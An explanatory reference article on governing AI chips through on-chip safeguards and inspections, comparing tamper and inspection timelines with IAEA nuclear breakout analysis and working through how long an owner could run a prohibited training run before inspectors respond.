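# Time to tamper, inspection intervals and the compute breakout window for governed AI chips

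## Safeguards on AI chips and the checks on them

A governed AI chip is an AI processor whose use is restricted by a law, a licence or an agreement between states. A safeguard built into the chip, or sealed around it, caps or records what the chip does. An owner who wants to break the limits can try to defeat the safeguard, and inspectors can visit periodically to check for tampering. Whether the arrangement holds depends largely on how long the owner needs to free enough chips from their safeguards, how long the tampering goes unnoticed, and how much forbidden computing the owner completes before somebody stops it. Nuclear inspectors have reasoned this way about uranium and plutonium for decades, but people have only recently applied the reasoning to AI chips, and much of that work concerns hardware that nobody has built yet.

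### Chips, FLOP and training runs

An AI chip performs simple arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition, on thousands of numbers at once. The best-known examples are the data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) of the American company Nvidia. One arithmetic operation on such a chip is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation. Much of the literature on governing chips uses Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, as its standard case. The H100 performs roughly 10^15 (a million billion) FLOP per second at the precision developers commonly use for training.

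An AI model consists mainly of weights, the billions or sometimes trillions of numbers that determine what output the model produces for a given input. In a training run, chips repeatedly process large amounts of text and other data, measure how far the model's output is from the desired one, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the difference. Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during the run so that they don't have to start over after a breakdown.

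Chips are easier to govern than a trained model's weights, which anyone who has the file can copy or send abroad. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review from the University of Chester, gives the usual three reasons: large training runs need buildings that draw a great deal of power, governments can restrict who gets the chips, and compute can be measured in FLOP.

Training the most capable general models of the day, known as frontier training, takes far more FLOP than a small group of chips can supply. A United States executive order of October 2023 required developers to report any model they trained with more than 10^26 operations. The next administration revoked the order in January 2025, but the figure is still a useful benchmark. A single H100 at full speed would need more than three thousand years to perform 10^26 operations. A hundred thousand of them would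 need just under twelve days if none ever waited for data, though in practice chips spend a good deal of time waiting. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what a frontier developer uses, and reports that the computing used for the largest runs grew more than fourfold a year over the previous decade.

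The chips also have to work together, each handling part of the job and constantly exchanging results, so developers put them close together and join them with very fast links. Startups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. Ansari treats this as a serious long-run threat to any scheme that relies on spotting large clusters, though it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the frontier. For now, the need for scale helps inspectors, because a cheat gains almost nothing from freeing one chip and has to free thousands.

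A prohibited run is a training run that a law or agreement forbids, usually because it exceeds a set number of FLOP. No major jurisdiction has such a ban. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, only imposes extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Better algorithms reduce the FLOP needed to reach a given capability each year, so a fixed limit permits increasingly capable models.

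### What a safeguard would do, and for whom

The simplest safeguard would be a meter that counts how much computing a chip does. The H100 already has counters for FLOP, memory traffic and power draw, which Nvidia designed for finding faults. Ansari considers them the cheapest basis for a meter but also the weakest, because people can access them through the chip's firmware, its built-in control software. A stronger proposal, FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), would put a second, smaller processor beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which would keep the count where the owner's software could not access it. It is unclear how much this would slow the chip.

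In a scheme by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, firmware would also log a fingerprint of the model's weights at intervals during training. The fingerprint is a short number computed from the weights, and it changes if they do. Inspectors would later examine a sample of chips and compare the fingerprints with the developer's account of what it trained. A log could also include the chip's location or which other chips share its network.

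Licensing is the most intrusive of these safeguards. The chip would work normally only while it held a valid licence, a digital message with a signature that only the issuer can produce. The chip would check the signature against a key the manufacturer had built into the hardware, give the owner a set allowance of computing, and deduct what was used. When the allowance ran out, the owner would have to apply for a new licence. In a design from the American research institute RAND, a chip whose licence has expired drops to 1 per cent of its normal performance.

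Export-control authorities want such functions because they lose track of a chip once a distributor has resold it. Domestic regulators lack independent figures on computing use, and Ansari points out that the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers to report their own. States that agreed to limit training would want assurance that the others were complying because, as O'Gara and colleagues argue, a party that suspects its rival of cheating has reason to race ahead itself. Chip owners sometimes want tracking too. Google's parent company already tracks the location of its in-house AI chips to guard against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, which cites Reuters.

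The exporter worries about a smuggler, the regulator about a company, and the treaty partner about a state with its own semiconductor laboratories.

### Tamper-evident, tamper-responsive, tamper-proof

Tampering with a tamper-evident device leaves a trace that an inspector can find. For example, the centre of a jam jar's lid pops up when somebody opens the jar, but the lid does not stop them from opening it.

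A tamper-responsive device reacts when it detects tampering. A shop's card terminal, for example, erases its secret keys if someone breaks into the case, and can then no longer take payments. A tamper-responsive AI chip would erase the keys it needs for its licence or its log, or would permanently disable itself.

A tamper-proof device is one that no relevant attacker can defeat, so the term means little until one specifies the attacker and the time available. The closest everyday example is a good safe. Testing laboratories rate safes by how many minutes they withstand a skilled attack with given tools. A good safe may keep out a burglar who must leave by morning, but not an owner who has it at home and can work on it without that time limit.

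A governed AI chip has to be protected from its own owner, whereas most security hardware protects the owner from somebody else, as a phone's lock protects its owner from a thief. The chip's owner keeps it in a private building, with staff, tools, other chips of the same design to practise on, and as much time as the inspection schedule allows. Existing protections do not fit this case. Nvidia designed the H100's protections for cloud data centres where several customers share the machines, and according to a RAND report that Ansari quotes, they "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

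Ansari argues that the threat depends on who owns the chips. Companies that want to avoid a fee or a reporting duty will mostly attack the software, and current techniques can in principle deal with such attacks. Well-funded groups outside government can physically attack some chips, though not on an industrial scale. A state with specialised laboratories can probably defeat the safeguards on any single chip, but Ansari judges that working through thousands one at a time would be economically implausible even for a state. The greater danger is that someone plants a weakness in a whole production run at the factory. Ansari concludes that a safeguard need not be tamper-proof, as long as it makes cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and private groups and leaves evidence when a state cheats.

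That argument is based on cost, with no timed attacks to support it, and it holds only if no single defeat works on every chip of the same design with little further work on each. Hardware security specialists call such a defeat a class break. If one is found, the cost per chip falls sharply, and the need to tamper with many chips is no longer reassuring.

### What exists in late 2026

Ansari's April 2026 review covers 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware and rates each on a four-step scale. Some get more than one rating because they exist in a rough version but not a robust one.

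| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working systems or prototypes exist | Physical inspection of data centres; coarse monitoring of electricity use; export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering, no fundamental research | Location checks by software; a registry of chips; remote checks on a chip's firmware, based on existing commercial features |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype | On-chip metering of FLOP; off-switches; licences enforced by the chip; the FlexHEG enclosure |
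| Speculative | An idea without a clear route | Training that starts only when several governments sign; built-in limits on how many chips can connect |

Ansari based the ratings on published documents and took the more cautious view where they disagreed. By these ratings, metering, proof of what a developer trained, and off-switches matter most for a treaty, but all three still need research. Ansari cites an estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop such functions, and that another 4 years would pass before enough chips in use carried them, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Inspection needs no new technology, but it takes many people and leaves gaps between visits.

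Location checks have progressed fastest since April. In the usual method, called a ping, a trusted server sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds places the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. In September 2026 a team at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology judged this method, with physical inspections to follow up leads, the most robust and feasible. The team's paper, *Tracking AI Chips*, also warns that location checks have significant shortcomings and that these have received too little attention.

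Operators use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool to verify which chips they have and where. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that it would require some overseas cloud providers to adopt the tool, and that it would check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, about as many as a single frontier run might use. It is a light program on the customer's servers, with no built-in positioning device or remote off-switch, according to the Chinese-language World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*. Because the customer controls those servers, the tool is weaker if the customer is the one cheating.

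The United States may soon require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China* reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The act, which was not yet law at that point, would oblige the Commerce Department to impose the requirement. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade body, had called such mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him in private, but never in writing, that they could of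 course track the chips.

None of these measures detects what the chips compute, so a chip that trains a forbidden model at its declared address would pass every location check. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026) notes that the authorities also could not switch off a chip they found in the wrong place; Foster plans a separate bill for 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before operating.

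The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would have required exporters to report credible evidence of tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. That duty covers only what exporters happen to learn, and it sets no standard for how well a chip must resist or record an attack. The text that a House committee passed in March 2026 lists "periodic on-site audits" as one option among several, but "periodic" does not specify a frequency. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a forum post whose author disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the word does not require surprise audits either, so an owner could remove the evidence before the auditors arrive.

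Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate on 3 December that the company had stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore company, after inspections of some shipments were blocked. He conceded that smugglers had taken Nvidia chips into China, but said that Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Megaspeed says that it complies with export law, and the Justice Department is investigating.

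### Prevention or detection

If a determined state can defeat any chip held in its own facilities, the remaining option is to detect the tampering before the owner finishes a prohibited training run or gets far enough for the saved weights to be useful.

If inspectors check every chip once every three months, their inspection interval, the longest time that can pass between two checks of the same stock, is three months. An owner who breaks the seals the day after a visit may leave traces that go unseen for almost the whole quarter. Since 100,000 freed H100s at full speed would need less than two weeks for 10^26 operations, detection would come far too late if the owner could free them all in a day. That would require a class break. Without one, the owner has to work on thousands of separate chips, which could take more than three months, and inspectors who arrive halfway through would find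 broken seals and no finished model. Whether detection comes in time depends on whether the inspection interval is longer than the time needed to free the chips and train the model, and researchers disagree about nearly all of these times.

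## Nuclear breakout time and timely detection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspection agency, chose its inspection intervals long before anyone proposed inspecting chips. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make any, and they let the IAEA check that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. These checks are called safeguards. Under the IAEA's standard agreement with these states, safeguards aim for timely detection of any diversion of significant quantities of material, and aim to deter diversion through the risk of early detection. The agreement defines neither "timely" nor "significant". *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) describes how a group of outside experts put numbers on both in 1977. The agency accepted the numbers as provisional guidelines,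 not requirements, and later added them to its glossary.

### From a bomb's worth of material to a schedule

The IAEA Safeguards Glossary (2022) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material at which inspectors can no longer rule out that a state could make a bomb. That is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that fuels the explosion. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 from about 0.7 per cent in natural uranium to at least 20 per cent in highly enriched uranium and about 90 per cent in weapons-grade uranium. The quantities include an allowance for material that a bomb-maker would lose in processing.

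Conversion time is how long a state would need to turn the nuclear material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The IAEA assumes that the state already has all the workshops, has rehearsed with substitute materials, and has built and tested every non-nuclear part of the device. Conversion time excludes transporting the material beforehand and assembling the bomb afterwards.

The edition of the glossary that Cochran quotes says that the time between diversion and detection should roughly match the conversion time. The agency's timeliness goals, its targets for how soon inspectors should notice that a significant quantity has gone, follow from that:

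| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| The same, in unirradiated compounds such as oxides | As above | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | As above | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Uranium below 20 per cent, including natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | One year |

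The IAEA estimates that a state could turn 8 kilograms of stored plutonium oxide into bomb parts in one to three weeks, so inspectors should check the store every month. If the same plutonium were still in spent reactor fuel, they would need to come only once a quarter, because the fuel is highly radioactive and the state would first have to extract the plutonium in a chemical plant.

The timeliness goals deal with a state that takes enough material for a bomb all at once. To detect a state that takes a little at a time, inspectors rely on bookkeeping, usually covering a year. They add the material that came into the plant to the opening stock, subtract what left, and check the result against what is physically there. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) likens this to an audit. The difference between the books and the stock is called "material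 unaccounted for", and it can come from theft or diversion, but also from powder stuck in the pipes or bad measurements.

The schedule now varies by state. The agency can accept longer intervals in a state where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity. In its newer plans, it also bases the frequency of checks on an analysis of how the particular state could acquire enough nuclear material for a bomb.

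### How to calculate a breakout time

Conversion time starts when the state already has the material. Iran was enriching uranium but had none at weapons grade, so negotiators trying to limit its programme needed a measure of an earlier stage. Breakout time usually means the time a state needs to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, a Washington Institute fact sheet that the former IAEA safeguards chief Olli Heinonen wrote during the 2015 talks, puts the amount at about 27 kilograms of uranium. At a little over 90 per cent enrichment, that contains the IAEA's 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

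In an open breakout, the state uses plants that inspectors already know about and relies on finishing before anyone can stop it. In a covert breakout, or "sneak-out", it uses secret plants, perhaps supplied with material from the declared ones. American intelligence agencies thought Iran was more likely to sneak out if it ever decided to build a bomb, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*. But the published breakout times describe the open case, because they assume the state uses all its known machines and material. A state that relied on secret sites alone would need much more time, though it might also go unnoticed for much longer.

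Heinonen also describes a "creep-out", in which the state exceeds a limit a little at a time. Under an interim agreement of November 2013, Iran was supposed to keep its stock of uranium gas enriched to 3.5 per cent below 7.5 tonnes. No IAEA report between then and his fact sheet showed the stock below that amount.

The arithmetic of breakout is simple. Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate uranium-235 from the slightly heavier uranium-238. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU), and it takes about 5,000 SWU to make one bomb's worth from natural uranium. Iran's first-generation centrifuge, the IR-1, did at best about 1 SWU a year, and in early 2015 about 9,000 of them were running:

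Breakout time = 5,000 SWU ÷ (9,000 machines × 1 SWU a year) ≈ 0.56 years

That is between six and seven months. But Iran also had a large stock of uranium at 3.5 per cent, and Heinonen calculated that using it would cut the time to three months, because most of the work goes into the early part of enrichment. By Cochran's figures, a plant that starts from 4 per cent uranium needs only about a third of the SWU needed from natural uranium. Iran also had nearly 9,000 more IR-1s standing idle, and Heinonen estimated that switching them all on would cut the time further, to four to six weeks.

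Before the agreement, the American government estimated Iran's breakout time at two to three months. In Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?*, a former official of the US National Nuclear Security Administration puts it "on the order of weeks" at the start of the negotiation. The estimates differ at least partly because it is unclear how quickly Iran could have started its idle centrifuges, and whether to count them at all.

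### The one-year target

The American negotiators had instructions to extend Iran's breakout time to a year and keep it there for at least a decade. According to Defense One, they could trade off the size of the uranium stock, its enrichment level, and the number and type of centrifuges, allowing more of one in return for less of another. The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, agreed in July 2015, let Iran keep 6,104 IR-1 centrifuges, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium, and limited its enriched stock to 300 kilograms at no more than 3.67 per cent. Before the agreement, Iran had around 19,000 centrifuges and 12,000 kilograms of uranium, some of it enriched to nearly 20 per cent.

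With 5,060 machines at 1 SWU a year each, the division above gives almost exactly twelve months from natural uranium. Heinonen reports that the machines had actually averaged between 0.75 and 1 SWU a year, and at 0.75 the result is nearly sixteen months. Using the permitted stock of enriched uranium shortens the time. The Arms Control Association accepts the official result of at least twelve months. During the talks, Heinonen calculated seven to eight months for a draft with 6,500 machines and 500 kilograms of stock, and said it was important to know what parameters Washington had used. The "one year" figure therefore depended on untested assumptions about how well old machines would perform in a breakout.

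In Heinonen's account, a one-year breakout time has to cover both detection and action. If Iran broke out openly, he expected the IAEA to notice within about two weeks, and its board to need another week or two to act, for instance by referring the case to the UN Security Council. If Iran tried to hide what it was doing, inspectors would depend on swabs from the plants, which pick up uranium particles that show how far the uranium has been enriched. The laboratories would need at least two months for the first set of swabs, and a second set and Iran's explanations would take at least another month. On his estimate, that left three or four months to respond, which he called "an extremely short time".

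### Iran after the agreement

The United States left the agreement in 2018, and in January 2020 Iran announced that it no longer accepted any limits on enrichment. Its stock was then a little over 550 kilograms, with nearly a quarter of it above the permitted level. The former official writing for Defense One said that neither they nor anyone else speculating in public knew the current breakout time, but that it was certainly still longer than before the deal. Inspectors were at the enrichment plants every day, so there was at least a reliable count of the stock and the machines.

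The stock kept growing, and by June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed the enrichment plants, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, according to The Korea Times' *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (2026). At 60 per cent, that contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, a little over ten times the IAEA's significant quantity, which is why it was widely reported as "enough for ten bombs". It needed only a little more enrichment to reach weapons grade, so Iran's breakout time had long since fallen below the year that the agreement had secured.

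The estimates that have circulated since then include the time to build the weapon, so they can't be compared with the agreement's twelve months, which covered only the time Iran needed to get the material. According to unnamed sources in Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*, American intelligence agencies thought before the strikes that Iran could produce the uranium and build a bomb in about three to six months, and afterwards in about nine months to a year. Iran and the United States have been at war since 28 February 2026, and in May The Express Tribune's *War fails to cripple Iran's nuclear capability* (2026) reported that the estimate had not changed after two months of fighting. American and Israeli assessments also disagree, which CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* attributes to the two countries' different doctrines, assumptions and tolerance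 of risk.

Any current estimate of Iran's breakout time rests on very poor information. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, and Iran has not let inspectors back into them. The IAEA had already lost track of Iran's centrifuges after the American withdrawal, and their number and location are unknown. The IAEA has never inspected a fourth plant, at Isfahan, which Iran declared the day before the bombing.

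The IAEA's timeliness goal for highly enriched uranium is one month. By November 2025 the agency had not seen Iran's stock for five months, and it called verification "long overdue" in a report described by ThePrint. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that in November 2026, after seventeen months, the agency told its members it could not rule out diversion. The whereabouts of a further 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium are also unknown, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The same article says inspectors were in Iranian facilities almost daily before June 2025, but even inspections that frequent depend on the state continuing to allow access.

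### Whether the goals leave enough time

Cochran, a physicist who has long criticised the IAEA's numbers, accepts seven to ten days as a fair conversion time for metal. By his reconstruction, Los Alamos made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less in 1945. He is puzzled by the one-month detection goal, because a state that took the metal just after an inspection could finish its bomb parts about three weeks before the next visit. He thinks even ten days would be too short for the agency's staff to write their report, let alone get it through the board and the Security Council, before the parts were finished. He also argues that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too large. He thinks the goals should match the lower end of each conversion time, but his main remedy is to keep the dangerous material and plants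 out of states without nuclear weapons, because he believes inspection can't give timely warning there.

Cost is the most practical objection to lowering the IAEA's significant quantity. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) describes it as a planning figure that people often mistake for the minimum needed for a bomb. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms of plutonium where the IAEA uses 8. If the IAEA did the same, Moore says, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is chronically short of money. He does not claim that the present figure is safe. He sees an arguable "hole" in the system if a state can divert enough for a weapon without the IAEA noticing, and he wants the agency to keep assessing how much that matters.

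Another defense of the goals is that they deter cheating. The conversion times assume that a state has everything else ready, which few states would, and a state planning to cheat can't be sure of getting through the month undetected. The IAEA expects the risk of early detection to deter states, but concedes that the effect is essentially impossible to quantify. Deterrence works only if the state fears what would happen after detection.

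Kuperman and colleagues argue that the IAEA can't meet its goals at some plants. The hardest case is a large reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent fuel to extract the plutonium. Such a plant might take in 800 tonnes of fuel a year, about 1 per cent of which is plutonium, or some 8,000 kilograms. If the inspectors' measurements are uncertain by 1 per cent, the plant's accounts can be off by 80 kilograms, or ten bombs' worth, even if nobody has cheated. The 1977 experts' guidelines call for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion, with false alarms less than 5 per cent of the time. To meet that standard, a loss has to be about three times the typical error, which Kuperman and colleagues put at 246 kilograms, more than thirty bombs' worth. The IAEA acknowledged that it could not reach the original standard for a single bomb's worth, and adopted a looser one based on what its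 instruments could detect. Weekly stocktaking would help, but a full stocktake of a large plant takes about a week.

The agency replies that book-keeping is only one of its tools. It also uses seals and cameras, and it searches the whole country for the processing site that a state would still need after diverting plutonium. On that basis it has reduced its checks at some declared plants. Kuperman and colleagues welcome the search for secret sites but object to weakening checks at the known ones in exchange. Reducing those checks is safe only if the agency can find every secret plant and the state can't send the material abroad for processing. Past cases give their doubts some support. Heinonen notes for The Washington Institute that the Iraqi and Libyan programmes went unnoticed for a time and that North Korea's advanced centrifuge plant came as a surprise.

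### Whether a bomb's worth is a bomb

Other critics think that breakout time makes the danger look closer than it is. The Arms Control Association points out that the calculation stops when the state has enough uranium gas for one bomb. The state would still have to convert the gas to powder and then metal, make the core, assemble the weapon and fit it to a missile, which would take several months or longer. It would also be strange to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty for one untested weapon, which might fail or be shot down. A state that wanted several would need more uranium, which would give others more time to discover and stop it.

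Those who keep the narrow definition reply that producing the material is the slowest part of making a weapon and the part that outsiders can see. The Arms Control Association itself says that a state could hide the later steps more easily. Its more recent analysis, *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes*, estimates that Iran would need months to build a crude device and a year or more to build a missile warhead, and again describes that work as harder to detect and disrupt. Much of the dispute comes from people using breakout time for the wrong purpose. It is a poor forecast of when a state will have a weapon, but a reasonable estimate of how long outsiders have to act while they still know where the material is.

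### What carries over to chips

The division that gives Iran's breakout time also gives the length of a prohibited training run, with FLOP in place of SWU. It gives the twelve days for 100,000 H100s. The sliders have counterparts too. A cap on the number of chips resembles the cap on centrifuges, and a partly trained model resembles a stock of partly enriched uranium. A developer that has lawfully trained a model up to the limit could resume from the last checkpoint and start the prohibited run with much of the computing already done.

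The IAEA's practice of assuming a well-prepared cheat also applies to chips, because inspectors are unlikely to know whether a chip owner has practised on spare chips or has its data and code ready. Heinonen's point that the time available has to cover both detection and action applies too. Chip inspections also face the sneak-out problem, because inspecting declared chips won't reveal a secret data centre full of smuggled ones.

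The threshold is less stable for chips than for plutonium. The amount of plutonium needed for an explosion hasn't changed since 1977, though experts still disagree about the 8-kilogram figure. A fixed FLOP limit would allow more capable models as algorithms improve, so a treaty would have to revise it regularly. But chips are easier to count. They are separate objects with serial numbers, while plutonium can stick to the inside of pipes, so an inspector can in principle account for every chip.

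The biggest difference is that inspectors can find missing nuclear material by measuring the stock, but they can't detect past misuse of a chip by counting chips. If a state removes 8 kilograms of plutonium, the stock remains short and inspectors can measure the shortage later, subject to the errors described above. A chip that has spent two weeks on a prohibited run is still in its rack. The run used electricity, but so would a permitted one, and the owner can store the resulting model weights anywhere. Inspectors therefore need a record made while the chip was computing, which the proposed meters and Shavit's logged fingerprints are meant to provide. These records would serve the same purpose as the accounts inspectors keep for uranium, but there would be no physical stock to check them against.

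If inspectors return to Isfahan after the gap in Iran's inspections, they can measure whatever uranium they find there and compare it with the 440.9 kilograms they last knew of. Inspectors who returned to a data centre after seventeen months could find every chip in place, but if the logs were missing or false, they could not tell from the chips what computations had been run.

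## How tampering, inspection, training and response times add up

A finished training run leaves so little behind that chip inspectors have to find the tampering while the run is still going. The inequality below shows when they can, given the tampering time, the inspection interval, the length of the run and the response lag. It is this reference's own arithmetic, not a published result. The length of the run is known in the literature as the compute breakout time, which is how long a given number of freed chips needs to complete the prohibited run. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as open questions how long this would be and how it would change with different on-chip safeguards.

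### One inspection cycle, day by day

Suppose an owner has N governed chips and wants to use all of them for a prohibited run of H FLOP. Inspectors check every chip every I days and always notice tampering that has left a trace. The owner knows the schedule and starts work just after a visit, on day 0.

The owner's staff spend the first V days removing the safeguards, leaving traces an inspector could see, such as broken seals. On day V, all N chips are unrestricted and the training run begins.

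At full speed, each chip performs a number of FLOP a day, written a. Because of the time they spend waiting, they achieve only a share u of that. Together they perform N × a × u FLOP a day, and the compute breakout time is:

H ÷ (N × a × u) days

The run therefore finishes on day V + H ÷ (N × a × u).

The inspectors come back on day I and find the traces. The chips keep running while the inspectors confirm what they have found, governments decide what to do, and somebody gets the chips switched off. All of that takes L days, the response lag, so the chips stop on day I + L. The breakout fails if they stop before the run finishes:

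I + L < V + H ÷ (N × a × u)

Moving L to the other side gives the longest inspection interval that is still safe:

I < V + H ÷ (N × a × u) − L

An owner who plans to tamper does best to start just after a visit, because each day of delay leaves one day fewer to do the same work before the next visit. The interval I therefore has to be the longest possible gap between two checks, not the average. If inspectors came on one random day in each quarter, their visits would be three months apart on average, but two in a row could be almost six months apart. The owner couldn't count on a long gap, though, so surprise visits may deter cheating even when the longest gap is too long to be safe.

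### Why practice on spare chips doesn't count

V is usually shorter than the full time-to-tamper, and much shorter than the whole project of defeating a safeguard. An owner's engineers might spend two years learning how to defeat the safeguard on chips bought for practice. That work leaves no mark on the governed chips for inspectors to find, and the engineers can finish it before day 0. The research delays the start of the breakout but doesn't lengthen the time between the first broken seal and the end of the run. The IAEA likewise assumes that a state has already rehearsed.

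The same goes for any work on the governed chips themselves that leaves no trace. The owner can do it before the inspectors visit and save only the visible work for afterwards.

The one exception is when the practice chips are also on the inspectors' register and the inspectors insist on seeing every chip, including broken ones. A ruined practice chip is then evidence, and the clock starts earlier. This wouldn't work for chips the owner had smuggled in.

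The inequality slightly favors the inspectors because it assumes that the run starts only when every chip is free. If staff free the chips at a steady rate and the owner can add each one to a run in progress, the average chip loses only half of V. The run then finishes about V ÷ 2 days earlier, so with a V of 60 days the inspectors would have about 30 fewer days.

### A run the size of Grok 4

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and this figure serves as H. The value of a comes from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which multiplies the H100's 10^15 FLOP a second by the 86,400 seconds in a day to get 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP a day. The remaining inputs are assumptions. The chips achieve 35 per cent of their full speed (u = 0.35), the response takes 30 days, and V is zero, as if the owner had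 a class break and could free every chip on the night after the visit. The traces would still be there at the next inspection.

With these inputs, the run needs about 16.5 million chip-days (the number of chips multiplied by the number of days each one runs).

| Freed H100s | Length of the run | Longest safe inspection interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 165 days | 135 days |
| 200,000 | 83 days | 53 days |
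| 500,000 | 33 days | 3 days |
| 1,000,000 | 17 days | None |

Quarterly inspections would be enough against 100,000 chips. The inspectors would arrive on day 90 and the chips would stop on day 120, with nearly three-quarters of the run done. Against 200,000 chips, they would arrive a week after the run had finished. With 500,000 chips, they would have to inspect the entire stock every three days. With a million, the run would finish on day 17, and the response would take until day 30 even if an inspector saw the first seal break.

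The 165 days for 100,000 chips is about fourteen times the twelve days they would need for 10^26 FLOP at full speed, because the run is five times as large and the chips work at about a third of full speed.

An ordinary developer would probably not run for that long. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) puts the economic limit on a training run at about four and a half months at current growth rates. But it also notes that regulation gives evaders a reason to run for longer, so inspectors can't assume a cheat will stop by then.

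### Which input matters most

The run length depends on four inputs, and a change in any of them has a proportional effect. Either doubling N or halving H halves the run. By contrast, each day of V adds a day to the safe interval, and each day of L removes one.

Suppose the inspection interval is fixed and the question is how many chips one owner can have before the inspectors would be too late. With the same run, the same 35 per cent and no tampering time, the limits are:

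| Inspection interval | Most chips, 30-day response | Most chips, 7-day response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 42,000 | 44,000 |
| 90 days | 138,000 | 170,000 |
| 30 days | 276,000 | 447,000 |
| 7 days | 447,000 | 1,180,000 |
| 1 day | 533,000 | 2,070,000 |

A faster response hardly helps if inspectors come once a year, because almost all of the delay is the wait for the visit. If they come every week, cutting the response from 30 days to 7 more than doubles the number of tampered chips they can tolerate. Going from weekly to daily inspections adds a lot of work for little gain if the response still takes a month. It makes sense to shorten the inspection interval or the response time, whichever is longer.

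Over the range of plausible values, the number of freed chips matters most. It could easily vary tenfold between owners, and an agreement can limit it directly by capping how many chips each owner may have. The cap would have to be on total computing power, because a chip that does three times as much computing as an H100 counts as three H100s.

The assumption that chips run at 35 per cent of full speed matters nearly as much, and inspectors can't observe the true figure in advance. To be cautious, Shavit assumes that chips reach full speed. At that speed the run takes 58 days on 100,000 chips, and the longest safe interval falls from 135 days to 28. With 200,000 chips, no interval is safe. No real cluster runs at full speed, but inspectors who wanted a margin for error would have to assume more than 35 per cent, so the intervals for the Grok 4 run are somewhat optimistic.

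H is also shorter if the owner resumes from a lawful checkpoint. Starting from 10^26 FLOP leaves only 4 × 10^26 to do, which takes 132 days on 100,000 chips and cuts the safe interval to 102 days. Governments might also want the chips to stop before the run is half done, so that the owner never holds a half-trained model. The safe interval would then be 53 days for 100,000 chips and 11 days for 200,000. Shavit suggests the same adjustment for his own scheme, in which inspectors normally catch a run within a set time after it ends. To catch a run before it ends, they would aim to detect it within a fraction of H and inspect chips on a rolling basis.

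The response may take longer than the assumed 30 days if the owner disputes the evidence. In the Iranian case, Heinonen allowed at least three months for swabs and explanations alone. With a 90-day response, the safe inspection interval is 75 days for 100,000 chips, and no interval is safe for 200,000.

A long enough V could make up for a lot of this. For quarterly inspections and a 30-day response to be safe, the visible tampering would have to take 37 days for 200,000 chips, 87 days for 500,000 and about 104 days for a million. It might take that long, since more chips take longer to convert, but that depends on how many the staff can convert in a day.

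### An agreement that runs out of time

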